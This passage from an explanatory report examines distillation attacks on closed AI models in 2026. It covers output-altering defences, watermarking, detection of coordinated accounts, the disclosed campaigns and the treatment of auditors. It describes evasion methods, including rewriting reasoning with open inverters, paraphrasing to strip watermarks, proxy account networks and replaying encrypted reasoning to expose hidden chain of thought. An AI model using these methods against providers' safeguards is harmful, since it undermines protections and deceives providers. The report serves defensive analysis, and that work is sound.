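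The average may also hide a successful attacker. IT之家 reports that the results combine six attacker models, which it doesn't name. If five of them had failed every time and the sixth had succeeded 5.4% of the time, the average would still have been 0.9%, but a real attacker would use the sixth. It is also unclear whether any of the six was an open model, so the test can't show how well an attacker limited to open models would do.

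OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together, so the figures don't show how much each defence contributed. Another provider couldn't use them to decide whether to spend money on training, classifiers or binding. OpenAI also ran the test itself and chose the attackers. An outside team might use methods that OpenAI hadn't considered, so an independent repetition would be much stronger evidence.

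Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. This estimate covers real attacks instead of a controlled test, but it also reflects other measures, such as banning accounts. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and KultureGeek points out that distillers may have moved to other providers. The two companies' figures are therefore not comparable.

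### Making answers less useful to a student model

Even if no reasoning leaks, a distiller can train a student model on the visible answers. Some proposed defences alter the outputs so that people can still use them but a student model learns less from them.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several defences and found that only removing the chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer, substantially harmed student models' mathematical ability. Removing it reduced their accuracy from a baseline of 67.8% to 31.4%, but did not affect code generation. Jiang concludes that defences that alter only the output are not enough to prevent this kind of copying in general.

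Even the result for mathematics may not hold against an attacker who uses an inverter to write substitute reasoning. A provider that tests removing the reasoning should therefore include this attack.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the reasoning while the model is writing it. The provider uses a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the attacker's, to estimate whether learning a possible next token $x$ would make a student worse at its task. To a first approximation, the estimate is proportional to

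$$\Delta(x)=\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta),\ \nabla\log p_\theta(x)\big\rangle$$

where $\theta$ is the proxy's weights, $\ell$ is its error on the task and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability it gives to the token. A positive value means that training on the token would increase the error. The provider then samples from

$$p'(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the original model's probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

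Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with $\Delta$ values of −0.5 and 0.5. At $\lambda=1$, their new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the token that would harm a student model is now the more likely one. Larger values of $\lambda$ harm the student more but also make the original model's answers worse for ordinary users.

Savani and colleagues found that this harmed student models even when they differed from the proxy, but the team tested only small open models. In trace rewriting, a related approach, a model rewrites the finished reasoning to make it less useful for training while keeping it readable and the answer correct.

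An attacker could respond to either method by discarding the altered reasoning and having an open inverter write new reasoning for the final answer. To prevent that, the provider would have to make the answers themselves worse, including for customers.

### Marking outputs to identify a student

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. It can mark the model's outputs with a slight preference for certain tokens. At each step, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the model favours tokens from one of them. A student model trained on enough marked text can pick up the same preference.

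To test a suspected student, the provider collects $T$ tokens of its output and counts the number $g$ that fall in the favoured half. Unmarked text should average $T/2$, and the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

If 550 of 1,000 tokens are in the favoured half, $z$ is about 3.2. A model without the mark would produce a result that high less than once in a thousand tests if the tokens are independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so the tester should count each one only once.

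Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected watermarks in an open student model when as little as 5% of its training text was watermarked. But an attacker who suspects a watermark can have an open model rephrase every answer before training. Rephrasing keeps much of the content but disrupts the watermark's token pattern, and the attacker can do it cheaply without sending the provider another request.

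A mark that survives in the student shows that the student learned from marked text, but not how its developer obtained that text. People post chatbots' answers on the public web, and the developer may have collected them there. To show that the developer harvested the answers deliberately, the provider also needs evidence of the queries.

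## Detecting extraction across many accounts

The original provider's records may show how a student model's developer got watermarked text, which the watermark itself doesn't show. They include the time and content of each request, the account that sent it and who paid. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used such records to accuse Chinese companies of distilling their closed models, and the American government made similar accusations.

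### Why one request rarely looks hostile

A request meant to collect training data can be an ordinary question. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

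Distillation is also a normal technique. Companies use it with permission to make smaller models that cost less or run on a customer's own device, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The wording of a request doesn't show whether the sender has permission.

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic says the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary accounts sends a certain kind of prompt on a given day. If 500 accounts that share a payment method behaved like ordinary accounts, about one of them would send that kind of prompt every two days. If 300 of them send it within an hour, they are almost certainly coordinated.

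But coordination can be innocent. If a university sets 300 students the same exercise, the students may send near-identical prompts from one network at the same time, on accounts the university pays for. So the provider also has to consider what the accounts ask for and how long they keep asking.

Distillers try to hide these patterns. Many buy access from proxy services that spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts, some on the provider's own interface and others on cloud platforms that resell the model. Anthropic found one service running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some resellers also remove details that could identify the user.

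Relayed requests are even harder to recognise. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Moonshot AI had passed its own customers' requests to Claude. People had presumably written these requests for their own purposes, so a classifier that used only the wording would have found little evidence of extraction.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges made up less than 1% of the total.

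DeepSeek's requests were unusual, though. In some, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. In others, it had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Zhang and colleagues later trained an open inverter for much the same task.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

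The September report covered ten days in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also said that Moonshot saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and then got Claude to turn it back into readable text in new sessions. Panfilov and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of replay.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes similar attempts on OpenAI's models. The attempts began at low volume on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by July 28.

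The three disclosures differ greatly in the number of requests per account. All the targets were closed models.

| Disclosure | Period | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Not stated | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, July peak | Two days | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

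Google has also reported a campaign, which involved more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In November, OpenAI said it was taking action against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

### What the averages mean for per-account limits

If a provider allows $c$ requests per account, an attacker who wants $N$ answers needs at least

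$$A=\frac{N}{c}$$

accounts. A lifetime limit of 100 would have forced the campaigns in Anthropic's February account to use 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. This would have made them more expensive, but a developer testing new software could reach the same limit in an afternoon. A daily limit wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted. Spread over three months, 670 exchanges is only about seven a day.

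At OpenAI's July peak, the average user sent two requests a day. Any limit per user low enough to stop extraction at that rate would make the product useless to ordinary customers, so OpenAI had to link the accounts to each other.

The overall average of 670 exchanges per account can hide heavier use, however. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which implies at least 3,400 per account. A per-account limit would have affected Moonshot much more than the average suggests.

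Small extractions are hard to detect with either approach. Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini to train their student models. At the average rate per account that Anthropic reported in February, that would take 15 accounts. An attacker who wants a system prompt may need only one account and a few messages, as the JustAsk test showed. Looking for patterns across accounts is therefore mainly a defence against large-scale distillation.

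### The evidence against the accused companies

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses and details attached to the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. The request details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans.

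This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers, because it connects the queries to particular people. But Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders have to rely on its account.

OpenAI was more cautious, attributing a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but saying it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor. It didn't say how many of the users were connected to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution. In November, OpenAI also blamed DeepSeek for some of the attempts on its models, according to OKDIARIO.

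Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on September 8, 2026, in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

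Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after that period and eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used the data for a later version of V3, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong.

The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. Training on its outputs isn't extraction from a closed model and doesn't require a fraudulent account. These problems don't undermine the providers' own evidence, but an auditor shouldn't treat every entry in the advisory as a separate confirmed case.

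China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on September 9. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Its response defends the technique but doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts. Moonshot had already denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. Z.ai did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later claims, according to The Straits Times.

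### How much the campaigns obtained

OpenAI described the 16,000 requests that it reported as "not necessarily successful" attempts and gave no success rate. The operators would have obtained 160 pieces of hidden reasoning if 1% had worked, or 8,000 if half had, almost as many as the examples Zhang and colleagues used to train a student model.

Most of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges presumably produced the ordinary answers that the distillers wanted, without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Outsiders don't know how many of those answers the companies kept, or how much better their models became as a result.

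According to the advisory, the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is at the core of these companies' development. The volume is large enough to be useful, since even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were 15 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used. But in their experiments, training on a closed model's answers alone made both open student models worse, so volume can be a misleading measure of benefit. Measuring the benefit would require comparing a model such as Kimi K3 with an otherwise identical version trained without the closed models' outputs, which only its developer could easily do.

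Anthropic's claim about GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, has the same problem. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says that Z.ai developed the model with cyber skills extracted from American models, and a US government centre has assessed it as the most cyber-capable open model so far. The assessment is not evidence of where GLM-5.3 got those skills.

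*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions on AI models. This is a reasonable objection to broad new laws, but a provider has less reason to wait for an answer before closing fraudulent accounts, because they break its rules whether or not the distillation works.

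### Bans, identity checks and shared warnings

Providers use classifiers to find suspicious requests and then look for connections between the accounts that sent them. Anthropic has also built tools that recognise the behaviour of coordinated groups. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts associated with distillation, some less than two hours after an operation began.

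Speed matters because accounts are easy to replace. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the earlier campaigns, others replaced them within hours. A ban is more effective if it also blocks the payment method or network used to open the next account. OpenAI responded to the July campaign by closing accounts and tightening its signup controls.

Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

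Sharing information helps because one provider may receive only a small part of a campaign's traffic. Suppose an operator sends 10,000 requests through five services. Each service receives 2,000, which may not stand out among its ordinary traffic. If the services compare network addresses and prompt templates, they can recognise the same operator on all five. OpenAI shared its July findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels, and it worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that had passed traffic through their services. The advisory recommends that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records.

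Anthropic's October estimate of a 90 to 99% reduction is for the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. The range is wide, since if distillers had been extracting a billion tokens a month, they would now be getting anywhere from 10 million to 100 million.

Anthropic took the measurement on its own platform, and no independent auditor has checked it. The measurement also counts only reasoning, so it would show complete success even if a distiller continued by collecting Claude's ordinary answers and having an open inverter write the reasoning. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the protection will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

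The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. This suggests it takes the problem seriously, since ignoring the accounts would have made it more money in the short term.

### False alarms and lost privacy

Even a low false-positive rate adds up over many requests. If the rate is 0.1% per request, the upper limit that Anthropic reports for its classifiers, and errors are independent, the chance that an innocent account triggers at least one alarm in $n$ requests is

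$$1-0.999^n$$

An innocent customer who sends four requests has a 0.4% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. For 670 requests, the chance rises to 49%, so a provider that banned accounts after a single alarm would lose about half of its innocent customers who sent that many. The provider needs to combine several kinds of evidence before banning anyone.

Linking accounts can also lead a provider to ban innocent customers. A person who buys access from a reseller may unknowingly share a network address or payment route with a distiller, and would lose access if the provider banned the whole group. An appeal to a human reviewer would help, but the reviewer might need to read the customer's conversations.

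The monitoring can also reach people who never signed up with the provider. Anthropic described one relayed request, which it linked to China's People's Liberation Army, that asked for analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. The same relays would also have sent Anthropic questions from ordinary Kimi users, who may not have known that Anthropic could read them. When providers exchange data about suspicious accounts, a company that wrongly flags a customer can also cause the others to suspect that customer. Sharing network addresses and prompt templates instead of whole conversations would reduce the harm.

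The advisory's most troubling recommendation is that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer could receive worse answers without warning and rely on them. The advisory says the accused companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers rarely do, so they may be less likely than distillers to notice the change.

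### Independent auditors

An independent audit can look much like extraction. Auditors send thousands of similar prompts, ask models about their instructions and try to recover text that the provider wants to hide. Panfilov and colleagues tested their replay method in early July, when OpenAI first saw similar activity at a low volume. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes them as eight researchers from seven institutions. A provider that saw only their queries, coming from several places, would have had trouble telling the project from the start of a distillation campaign.

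Volume alone wouldn't have shown whether a ban was warranted. The researchers decoded almost 20 times as many blocks as there were requests in OpenAI's two-day peak, but their work led providers to fix a serious flaw, and an early ban could have delayed the fix.

The reported false-positive rate doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly flags auditors. Most customers never send anything that resembles extraction, so the classifier could have a very low overall rate and still flag a large share of audits. Anthropic could run known audit prompts through its system and report the false-positive rate for them separately.

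Altered responses would be worse for an auditor than a ban, because the auditor might not notice them. Someone comparing two versions of a model could mistake an anti-distillation measure for a change in the model itself. An auditor can check for this by sending a few of the same questions from an unrelated account that has sent no suspicious queries. A consistent difference between the two accounts' answers would be reason to distrust the main results.

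Researchers already get some protection by reporting a flaw privately to the provider before publishing it. But they report it after running their queries, and if the provider closes their account halfway through, they may have nothing to report.

Protected research access would have to be arranged in advance. A provider could register an auditor's account, agree on the kind and number of queries, and promise to contact the auditor before blocking the account. The agreement should also bar the provider from secretly altering its answers and set how long the auditor must wait before publishing. The provider would still need to check identities, because distillers have already exploited research programmes.

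One drawback of registration is that the provider can treat auditors' accounts differently. An independent body could instead verify the auditors and open ordinary accounts for them, without telling the provider which accounts these were. If the provider's system flagged one, the body would confirm that it belonged to an approved audit, and the provider would restore access. Counting these cases would also show how often the system mistakes audits for extraction.
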